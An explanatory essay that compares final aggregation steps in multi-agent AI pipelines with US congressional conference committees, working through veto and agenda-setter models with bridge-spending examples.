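# Final-stage aggregation power in multi-stage AI deliberation

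## How AI pipelines and two-chamber legislatures arrive at a final text

A multi-agent AI system splits work among several AI agents, which are programs that run on a language model and can take steps on their own, such as searching the web or running code. Many of these systems work as a pipeline, a fixed sequence of stages in which the agents work on a question and pass on their output. The user usually wants one answer, so an aggregator at the end turns the several outputs into one. The aggregator may be another language model or a fixed rule, such as a vote count.

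Two-chamber legislatures have long had a similar problem. When the US House of Representatives and the Senate pass different versions of a bill, a conference committee, made up temporarily of members from both chambers, can negotiate a single text. In *The Institutional Foundations of Committee Power* (1987), the political scientists Shepsle and Weingast traced much of the power of congressional committees to this last stage. Their argument raises the question of how much of an AI pipeline's final answer comes from the agents that worked on it and how much comes from the step that combined their work.

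A conference committee's text goes to the President only if both chambers then vote for it. Most AI pipelines, by contrast, send the aggregator's output straight to the user, without a vote by the agents that did the earlier work.

### One question, three agents and an aggregator

Suppose a county official asks a pipeline how much the county should set aside next year for bridge repairs. Three agents work on the question separately. Agent A reads the county's inspection records and arrives at $3 million. Agent B looks up what similar counties spend and arrives at $5 million. Agent C reads the inspection records and also finds an engineer's letter about corroded bearings on one bridge. It adds the cost of replacing them and arrives at $9 million.

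Each agent researches the question and writes a short report with a figure and a few paragraphs of reasons. Most of its work, such as pages it opened but didn't use and estimates it tried and dropped, doesn't reach the next stage unless the agent includes it in the report. Some of this is by design. A2A, a protocol that lets agents from different makers delegate work to one another, allows an agent to advertise what it can do without exposing its plans, tools or prompts. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics*, see why companies like this, but they point out that it also makes the systems harder to debug and liability harder to assign.

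The aggregator starts from the three reports, not the evidence behind them. Suppose it returns "$5 million" with a sentence about what similar counties spend. The answer omits the corroded bearings, so the official can't tell from it that one of the agents found a letter about them. This happens without any malfunction, because reducing three reports to one figure loses some information, and in this pipeline the aggregator determines what is lost.

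The simplest aggregator is a vote, where a program counts the agents' answers and returns the most common one. This works well when answers can match exactly, as on a multiple-choice test, but badly for the bridges, where all three figures differ. A program could instead take the middle figure ($5 million) or the average (about $5.7 million). *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) mentions voting and averaging as ways for a group of agents to correct the errors of single members.

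A judge is a model that reads the candidate answers and picks one. Taking the most frequent answer or the judge's favorite is selection, because the system returns one of the candidates unchanged. A summarizer does synthesis. It writes a new answer from the candidates, which can contain sentences and figures that none of the agents produced. A model can also review a single draft instead of comparing several. The company blog post *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026) announced one example, Critique, a feature for Microsoft's research agent that separates generation from evaluation.

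An orchestrator has the widest job, since it divides up the task, assigns the parts to other agents, collects the results and usually writes the final answer. Reid and colleagues describe the arrangement as a hub with spokes and note that the delegates generally cannot see the full task. If the orchestrator splits the work badly or picks the wrong specialist, the mistake affects everything the delegates do afterwards. In one programming example from OpenAI, two subagents each read the notes for one software release, and a later step combines their findings into a summary that neither could have written alone. Agents A, B and C, by contrast, each had the whole bridge question and could have answered the official directly.

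(Some multi-agent systems have no single last step at all. Reid and colleagues also describe swarms, in which the agents talk to each other constantly and integrate their work collectively, with no central control.)

Several AI products in use in 2026 end with a synthesis step. Model Council, a feature sold by the AI search company Perplexity, sends a query to three models at the same time. According to Castellano's *What is Model Council?*, a synthesizer model then reviews their outputs and produces one combined answer that shows where the models agree and differ. In Grok's multi-agent model, the agents first discuss the query with each other. A designated leader agent then synthesizes the discussion and presents the final answer, according to xAI's *Model Capabilities*.

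A code sample from OpenAI's *Multi-agent* guide shows the discarding step clearly. Three agents review a proposed software change, one for correctness, one for security and one for missing tests. The prompt includes an instruction to reconcile conflicting findings and return a single prioritized review. The last lines of the sample keep only messages from the "root" agent that are labeled as a final answer. If the root agent leaves out a problem that the security reviewer found, the developer who runs this code won't see it.

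None of these descriptions includes a vote by the earlier agents on the finished answer. This is fairly thin support for a claim about "most" pipelines. Xiong and colleagues warn that production systems often expose only partial details of how they work, so the claim rests on published designs and could be wrong about private ones.

Some products soften the problem without adding a vote. A Microsoft feature in early access, also named Model Council, runs the same question through agents built on GPT and Claude. It keeps each model's full report, adds a summary of where they agree and diverge, and lets the user choose one report or combine them. The summary may still influence how the user reads the reports, but a user who suspects that it left something out can check them. In the bridge example, the engineer's letter would still be in C's report.

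### One bill, two chambers

Before a bill can go to the President, the House and Senate must pass the same bill in identical form. Passing two similar bills is not enough, and neither is passing two separate bills with identical wording, according to the Congressional Research Service's guide *Resolving Legislative Differences in Congress* (2026).

Say the House passes a bill that gives $5 billion to bridge repair, and the Senate then passes the same bill with $7 billion. The second chamber typically replaces the first chamber's whole text with its own rather than editing it line by line. The chambers now have two versions of one bill and two methods for agreeing on a single version.

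One method is to trade amendments. The House can accept the Senate's version, which settles the text, or amend the Senate's amendment and send the bill back. The Senate can then accept that change or amend it one more time. The House may not make another proposal after that, so it must accept the Senate's last version or disagree with it. In practice, committee leaders and staff from both chambers often work out a deal informally and present it as one of these amendments, which gets them much the same result as a conference with fewer formal requirements.

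The other method is the conference. Both chambers formally state their disagreement, agree to confer, and appoint conferees, the members who will negotiate for them. In the House, the Speaker appoints the conferees and must, under a House rule, choose at least a majority who generally supported the House's position. But the Speaker decides who qualifies, and members cannot challenge that decision with a point of order (a formal objection that someone has broken the chamber's rules). In both chambers, the chair and the senior minority member of the committee that handled the bill strongly influence who is appointed, and they almost always serve as conferees themselves. Each chamber can also vote to give its conferees nonbinding instructions, for example to hold out for $5 billion.

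Almost no rules govern how conferees negotiate, but there are rules about what they may agree to. They should deal only with the points on which the chambers differ, and stay within the range of the difference. If the House proposes $5 billion and the Senate $7 billion, the House conferees may accept only a figure from $5 billion to $7 billion. The limits are clear for sums of money but much less clear when the Senate has replaced the whole House text, because the conferees then have two complete bills and can write a third. The House can also vote to waive objections to a report that exceeds the limits.

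A majority of the House conferees and a majority of the Senate conferees must each sign the final agreement. The two delegations vote separately, so five senators have the same formal weight as 25 representatives. An aggregator built on this model would need a delegation from each of the three agents, and each delegation could block the agreement by refusing to sign.

The signed agreement is the conference report. It comes with a joint explanatory statement, which normally sets out the House position, the Senate position and what the conferees agreed on each point. Each chamber then debates the report and votes yes or no. Members cannot offer amendments, though both chambers have special procedures against certain provisions that break their rules. The chamber that agreed to the conference normally votes first, and it can also send the report back to the conferees. Once it approves the report,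 its conferees are discharged, so the second chamber has no committee to send the report back to and can only accept or reject it. If the second chamber rejects the report and the chambers find no other way to agree, the bill dies and existing law stays as it was.

Conferences have become rare. The Congressional Research Service reports fewer than five in each recent two-year Congress, down from dozens.

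Budget reconciliation, despite its name, is a separate procedure from settling differences between two chambers' bills. Congress starts with a budget resolution that instructs committees to write legislation on spending or taxes, and the resulting bill gets limited debate in the Senate, which protects it from a filibuster. Roll Call's *GOP budget blueprint adopted in House as Senate resists* (2026) reports, for example, that in July 2026 the House voted 216 to 214 for a budget resolution as a first step towards a $95 billion package, mostly for the Iran war. That vote came before either chamber had passed a reconciliation bill. If the chambers later pass different versions, they have to resolve the differences as they would for any other bill.

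### Ideal points, the status quo and a vote on a line

Shepsle and Weingast treat policies as points in space to work out which texts can survive a yes-or-no vote. Each legislator has an ideal point, the outcome he or she likes best. The status quo is another point, the policy that remains in force if no proposal passes.

A simple example is a choice of how much to spend on bridge repair, on a scale from 0 to 10 billion dollars. The status quo is 2, the amount current law provides. A hypothetical House has three members with ideal points at 3, 5 and 9, and each votes for whichever option is closer to their own ideal point. The member at 5 is the median voter. In a vote between 5 and 6, the members at 3 and 5 choose 5. In a vote between 5 and 4, the members at 5 and 9 choose 5. The median voter's position also beats every other point on the scale, because a move in either direction loses her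 vote and the votes of everyone on the far side of her, and together they are a majority.

The median voter also decides a vote between a proposal and the status quo. The status quo is 3 away from her position, so she prefers anything closer than that, which means anything between 2 and 8. At least one colleague always agrees with her. In general, if the median is at *m* and the status quo is at a lower point *q*, a majority prefers every point between *q* and 2*m* − *q* to the status quo. Shepsle and Weingast call these points the "win set".

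If we add a Senate whose median voter is at 7, she is 5 away from the status quo and would accept anything between 2 and 12, which includes everything on the ruler above 2. A conference report has to pass both chambers, so it has to fall in both win sets, between 2 and 8. A report at 9 would fail in the House. Reports at 5 and 7 would each pass both chambers, though the House would prefer 5 and the Senate 7. The approval votes rule out some texts but leave the conferees a range to choose from.

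Real bills rarely fit on one line. A bridge bill might also have to settle which states get the money. Shepsle and Weingast work with two or more dimensions. For almost every arrangement of ideal points in that setting, some other proposal can beat whatever proposal is on the table, so there is usually no equivalent of the unbeatable 5.

The three agents fit on the same ruler if the marks stand for millions instead of billions, with A at 3, B at 5 and C at 9. The status quo is what happens if the pipeline returns no new answer, perhaps last year's budget figure or no action. The analogy is imperfect because a legislator's ideal point is a preference, while an agent's figure is an estimate that can be right or wrong. If the bearings are corroded, 9 may be the correct answer, and 5 would then be wrong even though it is the middle figure. A last step that overrules the majority could therefore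 do harm or give the official the answer they needed.

### Three ways to dominate

The claim that the last step "dominates" a pipeline can mean several things. An agent is indispensable if the system produces no usable output without it. It is decisive if its choice changes the outcome while every other agent's output stays the same. Its pull is how far it moves the outcome towards its own preferences or errors.

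An aggregator can be indispensable and nothing more. Suppose a program takes the middle of the three bridge figures, and a last model only has to write that figure into a form that the county's budget software can read. A second program checks the form and makes the model try again if the figure isn't 5. Take the model away, and the budget software receives nothing that it can use. Yet whatever the model writes, the only figure that can get through is 5, so the model is not decisive and its pull is zero. (This assumes that it does eventually fill in the form. If it could refuse for good, it would have a veto over the finished answer, and that is a real power.)

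If a researcher removes the aggregator and the pipeline fails, the researcher learns that the pipeline needs the aggregator, but very little about whether the aggregator influenced the answer.

Without the check, the last model can write any figure. The three reports still contain 3, 5 and 9, but the county may get 5 or 9 depending on what the last model does, so that model is now decisive. Earlier agents can be decisive too. When a program takes the middle figure, agent B can move the result from 5 to 6 by changing its estimate to 6. Agent A would not change the result by moving from 3 to 4, but it would by moving past B to 7. B is not indispensable, since the program could still work out an answer from A and C if B dropped out.

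Conference committees are often in B's position. The chambers can trade amendments instead of holding a conference, but when a major bill does go to conference, the conferees usually determine its final form and content, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Pull is the hardest of the three to measure. Suppose the last model would have answered 8 if the official had asked it alone. If it reads the three reports and writes 5, the middle estimate, it has not moved the result, although it was free to write something else. If it writes 7, it has moved the result by 2 towards its own view. Measured from the average of the three estimates, however, the same answer shows a pull of only about 1.3, so a claim about pull doesn't mean much until someone specifies what the pipeline would have returned otherwise.

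## The power to reject the finished text

The simplest power a last step can have is to accept or reject the text from earlier steps. If it rejects the text, the status quo stays in force. Shepsle and Weingast call this power an ex post veto. They argue that it changes how people vote at earlier stages, even if nobody ever uses it.

Shepsle and Weingast began with a puzzle about congressional committees. A committee usually writes the first version of a bill in its area, and it can keep the bill from reaching the floor, which political scientists call gatekeeping. But a majority of the House can pull a bill out of committee with a discharge petition, which takes 218 signatures, and members can amend a bill once it reaches the floor. Yet members rarely use the petition, and they sometimes vote down amendments that a majority seems to like. The usual explanation was that members defer to each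 other's committees. They leave farm policy to the Agriculture Committee, for example, and expect the same courtesy for their own committees. Shepsle and Weingast thought this described the behavior without explaining it, because a majority will often have something to gain by breaking the arrangement.

Committees can sometimes punish people who cross them. When Senator James Buckley of New York tried to shrink a large rivers and harbors bill, the only result was that New York lost a project, which the chairman of the Senate Public Works Committee helped bring about. But punishment works best for committees whose bills come up regularly and contain separate benefits for many districts, and many committees don't handle such bills.

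### Why going first leaves a committee exposed

Shepsle and Weingast argue from a diagram of three legislators, and the numbers below are one set that fits it. Suppose a bill covers two kinds of spending, so that (7, 2) means $7 billion for road bridges and $2 billion for rail bridges. Member 1 wants to spend nothing on either, so her ideal point is (0, 0). Member 2's is (5, 6). Member 3's is (10, 0), and for simplicity she is the whole committee. Current law, the status quo, is (5, 0).

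For any text *x*, the preferred set *P*(*x*) of a member contains every text that the member likes better than *x*. If members care only about distance, this is the inside of a circle that has the member's ideal point at its center and passes through *x*. The win set *W*(*x*) is again every text that some majority likes better than *x*. With three members, any two are a majority, so a text is in *W*(*x*) if it lies inside at least two of the three circles:

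*W*(*x*) = (*P*₁ ∩ *P*₂) ∪ (*P*₁ ∩ *P*₃) ∪ (*P*₂ ∩ *P*₃), with each *P* taken at *x*.

The committee proposes a bill *B* at (7, 2). Its distance from member 3 is √(3² + 2²), or about 3.61. The table gives the other distances, and each member prefers the text with the smaller distance.

| Text | Member 1 (0, 0) | Member 2 (5, 6) | Member 3, the committee (10, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo (5, 0) | 5.00 | 6.00 | 5.00 |
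| Bill *B* (7, 2) | 7.28 | 4.47 | 3.61 |
| Amendment (3, 3) | 4.24 | 3.61 | 7.62 |
| Amendment (5, 4) | 6.40 | 2.00 | 6.40 |
| Amendment (6, 2.5) | 6.50 | 3.64 | 4.72 |

Members 2 and 3 both prefer the bill to the status quo, so it would pass if nobody could amend it. But the floor first votes on whether to replace the bill with an amendment, and then chooses between the winner and the status quo.

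Suppose member 1 proposes (3, 3). Members 1 and 2 are closer to (3, 3) than to the bill, so the amendment wins by two votes to one. They also prefer it to the status quo, so it becomes law. The policy is now 7.62 away from the committee, which could have kept the distance at 5 by never releasing a bill.

Some amendments that would beat the bill still fail. Member 2 much prefers (5, 4) to the bill, and member 1 prefers it too. But if it replaced the bill, it would then face the status quo, and members 1 and 3 would vote it down. Member 2 anticipates this and votes for the bill, because she prefers the bill (4.47 away) to the status quo (6 away). Shepsle and Weingast assume that every member looks ahead like this. A successful amendment therefore has to be in the win sets of both the bill and the status quo, as (3, 3) is.

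Careful drafting gives the committee only limited protection, because almost every bill has some amendments that would beat both it and the status quo. Some of those amendments would still leave the committee better off than current law, but the committee can't choose which one the floor adopts. If it expects the floor to adopt (3, 3), it should withhold the bill, and member 2 then loses a bill she would have welcomed. Withholding the bill doesn't fully protect the committee either, because members 1 and 2 could use a discharge petition to bring (3, 3) to the floor themselves.

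### What changes with a veto at the end

Member 3 now gets one more move. After the floor has finished, the committee can accept the text or restore the status quo. It would reject (3, 3) because that text is 7.62 away and the status quo is only 5 away.

Member 2 knows this when the amendment comes up. A vote for (3, 3) is now in effect a vote for the status quo, which she likes less than the bill. So she and member 3 vote for the bill, the amendment fails, and the bill passes.

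Member 2 votes against an amendment that suited her better than the bill, which an observer might call deference. The committee has not vetoed anything, but its power to veto has moved the outcome about 4 units closer to its ideal point than (3, 3) is (the distance falls from 7.62 to 3.61). A researcher who measured the committee's influence by counting its vetoes would measure it as zero.

The veto doesn't protect the committee from the amendment (6, 2.5), which members 1 and 2 prefer to the bill. The committee likes the amendment less than its own bill and may threaten to veto it. But once the floor has adopted it, the committee has to choose between a text 4.72 away and a status quo 5 away, and it will accept the text. The others know that, so the threat isn't credible and the amendment passes.

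Member 2 could go further and propose an amendment at (6.3, 3.2), which would also beat the bill but leave the committee 4.89 away from the policy, barely better off than under current law. The veto guarantees the committee a result no worse than the status quo, but any improvement depends on which amendments the other members offer.

The veto also helps member 2. A cautious committee without a veto never releases the bill, so she is left with current law. The veto makes it safe for the committee to release the bill, and she then gets either the bill or something she likes more. Member 1 loses, since she preferred current law to the bill. A power to block change can therefore make change possible, because it removes the committee's reason to block the bill at the start.

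Member 1 has good reason to propose (3, 3) even if a veto is sure to follow, because she wants the status quo and a veto would restore it. Her plan works if member 2 can't vote strategically, for example because member 2's voters like the amendment and would not forgive a vote against it. Shepsle and Weingast call such a proposal a "killer amendment".

Shepsle and Weingast explain why discharge petitions are rare in a similar way. A majority can force (3, 3) out of the committee, but the committee can still veto it at the end. They say that even when a petition got its 218 signatures, the bill almost never became law. A petition for (6, 2.5) would be worth the effort, since the committee would not veto it.

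### A veto is worth more when the status quo is good

Member 3's veto has some force because current law is a tolerable fallback for the committee. Miller (2000), in *Veto Games*, works out how a veto's force depends on the fallback for a president and a legislature whose ideal points lie on a single line.

Suppose a president wants to spend 4 and the median legislator wants 7. If the status quo is 0, the president prefers anything between 0 and 8 to keeping it, so the legislature passes 7, the president signs, and the veto has no effect. If the status quo is 3, the president will accept only figures between 3 and 5, so the legislature can get at most just under 5. If the status quo is already 4, the president would veto any change.

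The president has the same powers and the same preferences in all three cases. Only the fallback differs.

Miller also compares actors who look ahead with actors who don't. With a status quo of 3, a legislature that doesn't look ahead passes 7 and the president vetoes it. The policy stays at 3, even though both sides would have preferred 4.5. A legislature with foresight passes something just under 5, and the president never has to use the veto. (This assumes that the legislature knows exactly what the president will accept. If it guesses wrong, a veto can still happen.)

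A president who can make a binding promise is much stronger. Suppose the status quo is 0 and the president commits in advance to reject everything except 4. The legislature prefers 4 to 0, so it passes 4. The president gets exactly what he wanted, although his veto had no effect without the promise. Member 3 could use the same kind of promise to protect the bill from (6, 2.5), but only if the others believed that the committee would choose the status quo over a text it likes slightly better.

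### When both chambers want a change and can't get it

In Congress, committees get their second chance at the conference stage, because most conferees come from the committees that handled the bill and either delegation can refuse to sign. In Shepsle and Weingast's model, a change from the status quo *q* is therefore possible only if at least one text belongs to four sets at once:

House *W*(*q*) ∩ Senate *W*(*q*) ∩ House delegation *P*(*q*) ∩ Senate delegation *P*(*q*) ≠ ∅

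In words, a majority on each floor and a majority of each delegation must all prefer the same text to current law.

On the earlier ruler for bridge spending, the status quo is at 2 and the House and Senate medians are at 5 and 7, so both floors would accept anything between 2 and 8. If the House delegation is at 6 and the Senate delegation is at 9, both delegations would also accept anything in that range, so a change is possible. Suppose the delegations agree on 7.5 and both chambers approve it.

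The status quo is now 7.5. The next year, majorities in both chambers and the House delegation want to cut spending to 7. The Senate delegation, which prefers 9, refuses to sign, so spending stays at 7.5.

No other figure would do better. Because 7.5 lies between 6 and 9, a lower figure is worse for the Senate delegation and a higher one is worse for the House delegation. The same holds for two kinds of spending if the settled text lies on the straight line between the two delegations' ideal points and each delegation cares only about distance from its own. Majorities in both chambers can therefore dislike a settled text, agree on a replacement, and still fail to get it through a conference.

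Oddly, the model implies that an election can change a chamber's median without changing policy. If voters replaced half the House and its median fell from 5 to 3, spending would stay at 7.5 as long as the delegations' preferences stayed the same. But if the Senate delegation moved from 9 to 7, a cut to 7 would pass, even with no change on either floor. Shepsle and Weingast cite the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection and antitrust agency, as a real case. Its policy changed direction after a large turnover on its Senate oversight committee in the 1970s, without a matching turnover in the House. That fits the model, though one agency can't show how common the pattern is.

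If both chambers want 7, they have a fairly obvious way out of this deadlock. The House could pass a bill at 7 and the Senate could pass it unchanged, so it would never go to the conferees.

### Krehbiel's objection

The political scientist Keith Krehbiel attacked the model on this ground within months. He argued that committees had never had a veto that their chambers could not circumvent, and that the chambers constrained them heavily. Krehbiel, Shepsle and Weingast (1987) debated the question in *Why are Congressional Committees Powerful?*, published in the same journal as the original article.

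Evans (2011), in *Congressional Committees*, describes the procedures behind the objection. Only a small fraction of bills go to conference. The chambers can skip it if one accepts the other's version or if they trade amendments ("ping pong"). If they hold a conference, the House rule on conferees requires the Speaker to pick mostly supporters of the House's version. In the three-member example, a Speaker who followed that rule after (3, 3) passed would send members 1 and 2 to the conference, and the committee would have no veto.

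Shepsle and Weingast defended their model in response. They had already admitted most of these facts in their original article, where they noted that the chambers can return to trading amendments or appoint new conferees after a failed conference, and that perhaps three-quarters of public laws never reach a conference. But they argued that nearly all major bills went to conference, and that a failed conference often did irreparable damage to the search for an agreement.

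Shepsle and Weingast were less sure about the Speaker. In practice, Speakers mostly appointed the people whom committee chairs suggested, after some bargaining. Committees would lose their second chance without this habit, but the model does not explain it. They suspected that it had to do with what leaders must do to stay in office, but did not pursue the question.

The claim about major bills holds up well for the following decade. *Tricameral Legislating* (Grossman 2006) cites a count of major measures on which the chambers still had to settle their differences in the three Congresses from 1993 to 1998, and 78% of these went to conference. That answers the complaint that conferences were too rare to matter, but it doesn't show that the chambers had to use them, since a majority might agree to a conference because it expects to like the result.

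A 1972 fight over the minimum wage, described in Nagler's (1989) *An Examination of Strategic Opportunities Provided by the Conference Committee Procedure*, shows what legislators can lose by avoiding a conference. The House Education and Labor Committee proposed raising the minimum wage for most workers outside farming from $1.60 an hour to $2.00 and covering six million more workers. The House replaced the proposal with a weaker one by 217 votes to 191, then passed the amended bill by 330 to 78. The Senate passed a bill close to the committee's original. House conservatives expected conferees from the committee to happily accept the Senate's version, so they fought the motion to go to conference. The motion failed twice, by 190 to 198 and by 188 to 196.

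So Krehbiel was right that the House could keep a committee from deciding the final text. But no minimum wage bill passed that year, the same result as if the conferees had used a veto. The old minimum of $1.60 stayed in force, although a large majority of the House had voted to raise it.

The next year's bill did go to conference, and opponents again complained that the House conferees had given in to the Senate. The House then adopted the rule about choosing conferees who had supported its position. Because the Speaker judges who qualifies, Nagler treats a committee's veto as conditional. In his model, the Speaker acts for the majority party, and the committee keeps its veto only when most of that party's members prefer the status quo to what the House wants.

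Nagler also doubts that the veto can explain why members defer to a committee on the floor. He argues that if policy options lie on a single line, a committee would veto only a change in a direction it opposes, and in that case it would not have released a bill at all. The veto could explain why committees hold bills back, but the threat would be gone once a committee released one.

That goes a little too far. Suppose the status quo is 2, the committee wants 3 and the floor wants 5. Both want to spend more, but the committee would rather keep 2 than accept 5. If the committee can reject the final text, the floor does best to pass something just under 4, which the committee will accept. The veto cuts the increase by about a third and gives the committee a reason to release the bill. Nagler's argument works better when the committee wants a bigger change than the floor does, as in the minimum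 wage fight. His evidence is a separate problem for the model, because he found no sign of deference to the committees when he estimated what legislators wanted on appropriations bills from 1973 to 1980. He studied only one pair of committees, but they handled some of the most important bills in Congress.

The reasoning about vetoes still holds. If a text can't take effect without an actor's consent, nothing that the actor ranks below the status quo will get through, and people who foresee this will adjust what they propose. Krehbiel's objection is about whether committees really had such a veto. They had it only partly, because a chamber could go around them if it was willing to spend time or effort, or to lose a bill.

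Avoiding a conference seems to have become easier. The Congressional Research Service's *Whither the Role of Conference Committees* describes the exchange of amendments as increasingly prominent on significant legislation, and conferences have become rare. This most weakens the claim that a settled text can survive opposition from majorities in both chambers, since that claim depends on the chambers having no way around a conference. Evans calls the evidence for committee power through conferences mixed, and it may be weaker still for Congress as it works today.

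### An AI reviewer that can only approve or reject

An AI pipeline can fit the model better than Congress does. If the code sends nothing to the user without a reviewer's approval, the earlier agents can't appoint a different reviewer or pass their answer to the user some other way unless the developer builds a way to do so.

In the county's bridge example, suppose a program returns the middle one of the agents' figures, $5 million. A final model then approves or rejects that figure but can't change it. The model's own estimate is $8 million, and it rates figures higher the closer they are to that.

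If the default is last year's budget of $2 million, the reviewer approves $5 million, since 5 is closer to 8 than 2 is. It would also have approved agent A's $3 million and agent C's $9 million, so its veto makes no difference in any of these cases. If the default is $7 million instead, the reviewer rejects $5 million, and the county sets aside $7 million. The agents, their reports and the reviewer haven't changed, but the reviewer now overrules the agents. Whoever chose the default had a large say in the county's budget, perhaps without thinking of it as a decision about bridges.

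A reviewer may approve an answer it knows is bad. Suppose it has read the engineer's letter about corroded bearings and correctly believes that the county needs $9 million. If the proposed answer is $5 million and the default is $2 million, the reviewer should approve the answer even though it omits the letter, because rejecting it would leave the county with only $2 million. The veto protects the county from results that the reviewer ranks below the default, but a figure that is much too low can still rank above it.

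Often the default is no answer, which has no place on the ruler. The reviewer then has to judge how bad it is to give no answer. A reviewer told that any error is unacceptable may reject most drafts, while one told that the official must have a figure by Friday may approve nearly anything. To know how much power the reviewer has, a developer needs to look at these instructions as well as its skill in spotting mistakes.

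A fixed rule can give the reviewer still more power. A program that rejects every figure below $7 million will do so even when the default is far worse than the rejected figure. Miller's president is so strong because he can make this kind of binding promise, which is easier to enforce in software than in politics. If agents have been told the rule and their goal is to get their answer to the official, they have a reason to aim for $7 million regardless of their evidence.

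If the agents don't anticipate the reviewer, the more likely harm is that a compromise is lost. For example, if the default is $2 million, a reviewer that mistakenly believes $3 million is enough will accept figures between $2 million and $4 million. The agents send $5 million, the reviewer rejects it, and the county gets $2 million. A figure of $3.9 million would have been closer than $2 million to both the agents' middle figure and the reviewer's own.

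## The power to make one offer that cannot be amended

An actor who writes the text, knowing that everyone else can only accept or reject it, doesn't have to wait for somebody else to write an acceptable one, as an actor with only a veto does. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) worked out how far such an actor can move the result. Political scientists call their analysis the setter model, after the "agenda setter" who makes the offer.

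Romer and Rosenthal had in mind local referendums in which, for instance, a school superintendent proposes next year's budget and the residents approve or reject it. Because the superintendent has no competitor, a median voter who rejects a budget as too large isn't offered a smaller one and gets whatever fallback the law prescribes. Economists usually assumed that public spending would end up at the median voter's ideal point, but that assumption relied on two candidates competing for office and both promising it.

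### How far one proposer can go

Suppose the median voter is at 0 on a line, the status quo is at 0.6 and the proposer is at −0.8. The median voter accepts any offer no farther from her than the status quo, which means anything from −0.6 to 0.6. (Romer and Rosenthal assume that an indifferent voter votes yes.) The proposer wants the lowest point in that range, so he offers −0.6 and it passes. A proposer at −0.4 would get his ideal point by offering it, since it is already in the range.

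The median voter gains nothing from the move to −0.6, because the policy is as far from her as it was before. She cast the deciding vote, but the whole benefit went to the proposer and those on his side.

In general, if the proposer's ideal point *s* is below the median *m* and the status quo *q* is above it, the outcome is

*x* = max(*s*, 2*m* − *q*).

The table applies the formula with the median at 0.

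| Status quo | Offers the median voter accepts | Outcome with a proposer at −0.8 | Outcome with a proposer at −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.2 to 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 0.6 | −0.6 to 0.6 | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| 0.8 | −0.8 to 0.8 | −0.8 | −0.4 |
| 1.0 | −1.0 to 1.0 | −0.8 | −0.4 |

A worse status quo makes the median voter willing to accept a wider range of offers, so the proposer can get an outcome closer to his ideal point, until he can get the ideal point itself. The right to make the only offer is therefore worth most when voters dislike the status quo, whereas a veto is worth most when its holder likes it.

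The proposer can't always use this power. If his ideal point were 0.8, on the same side as the status quo of 0.6 but farther out, every offer that could pass would be worse for him than the status quo. He would make no offer, and the policy would stay at 0.6.

### Old bridges and school budgets

One of Romer and Rosenthal's examples is a highway department that wants to replace a bridge and spend as much as possible. The voters can approve the plan or keep the old bridge. In the model, the worse the old bridge is, the more spending the voters will approve. If it is bad enough, they approve a new bridge so expensive that every voter would have preferred to spend less. In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, by contrast, if the county should build a new bridge at all, the right size for it doesn't depend on the condition of the old one.

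Oddly, the model implies that a median voter who wants to keep spending down can be better off when officials are free to spend some money without her consent. If she wants to spend $5 million and the fallback is nothing, the department can get up to $10 million. If the law lets the department spend $3 million without asking anyone, it can get at most $7 million.

Romer and Rosenthal applied the same reasoning to a 1976 proposal in Congress for "zero-base" reviews, under which federal programs would have to justify their whole budgets every five years. They suspected the proposal could strengthen the agencies it was meant to control. Most members would not accept zero funding for national defense, so an agency in that position could threaten them with a very bad fallback.

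The model can be tested in Oregon, where school districts needed voters' approval only for budgets above a legal limit. Romer and Rosenthal describe this limit, slightly simplified, as a base linked to the district's 1916 spending that grew by 6% a year. By 1978 each dollar of base had grown to about $37. Suppose the median voters in two districts both want to spend $1 million. One district has a base of $20,000, so its fallback is about $740,000, and a superintendent who wants the biggest possible budget can get about $1.26 million. The other has no base, so a superintendent with the same aim can get $2 million. The model therefore predicts that, other things being equal, districts that spent little in 1916 should later spend more. If the median voter controlled the budget, the fallback shouldn't affect spending.

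These predictions depend on the strong assumptions that the proposer knows exactly what the voters want, everyone votes, and there is only one vote. Rosenthal himself wrote in a later chapter, *The Setter Model* (2012), that the theory puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics. The direction of the effect is easier to believe than its size. A superintendent who isn't sure what residents will accept would probably ask for less than $2 million.

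### A second offer from the other side

Romer and Rosenthal ended by leaving open whether the result would return to the median if several groups could compete for the right to make the offer, or whether the setter would keep some of its power.

The political scientist Josh Ryan studied this in 2014 for conference committees in US state legislatures. A conference report fits the setter model well because members must accept or reject it as it stands. But in a few chambers, a minority of the conferees may file a competing report, and the chamber then chooses among the two reports and the status quo.

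The median is still at 0, the status quo at 0.6 and the majority of the conferees at −0.8, and the minority is at 0.4. If the majority offers −0.6 as before, the minority can win by offering 0.4, which is closer to the median voter. The majority would do better to offer −0.3, which beats 0.4. But then the minority can win with 0.2, and the majority can answer with −0.1. Each side can beat any offer that isn't at 0 with one slightly closer to 0, and would rather do that than lose. The offers stop changing only when both are at 0.

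A report at −0.6 could pass only because the alternative was 0.6. The median voter now has a better alternative, so the status quo no longer helps the majority.

A second report gives the median voter her ideal point, 0, only if the two proposers are on opposite sides of it. If the minority were at −0.4 instead, it would offer −0.4. The majority at −0.8 could beat that only with an offer closer to 0, which it likes less, so the outcome would be −0.4. The median voter would still be better off than with one report at −0.6. A rule that guarantees a second report therefore helps her less when both proposers are on the same side of her.

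A second chamber complicates both versions. If its median is at 0.2, which is 0.4 below the status quo of 0.6, it accepts offers from −0.2 to 0.6, so a single proposer at −0.8 has to settle for −0.2 instead of −0.6. (If the second median were at 0.8, the first chamber would want to move down from 0.6 and the second up, so no offer would pass.) Competition would push reports towards the range between the two medians, from 0 to 0.2. No report within that range wins, because one chamber prefers a report at 0 and the other a report at 0.2, so one chamber still has to give way or the bill fails.

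Uncertainty about the median also keeps the offers apart. Suppose the median voter is equally likely to be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.4, and each proposer's loss grows in proportion to the distance from his ideal point. With one report, the majority's best offer is −0.4, which passes if the median is below 0.1, a probability of five in eight. With two reports, the majority offers −0.4 and the minority 0.4, and each wins half the time. Moving to 0 would raise the majority's chance of winning from a half to three quarters, but it would cut what the majority gains by defeating the minority's report from 0.8 to 0.4, so the majority stays at −0.4. Competition here gives the median voter a choice between two texts, one of which always beats the status quo, but it doesn't bring the text to the middle.

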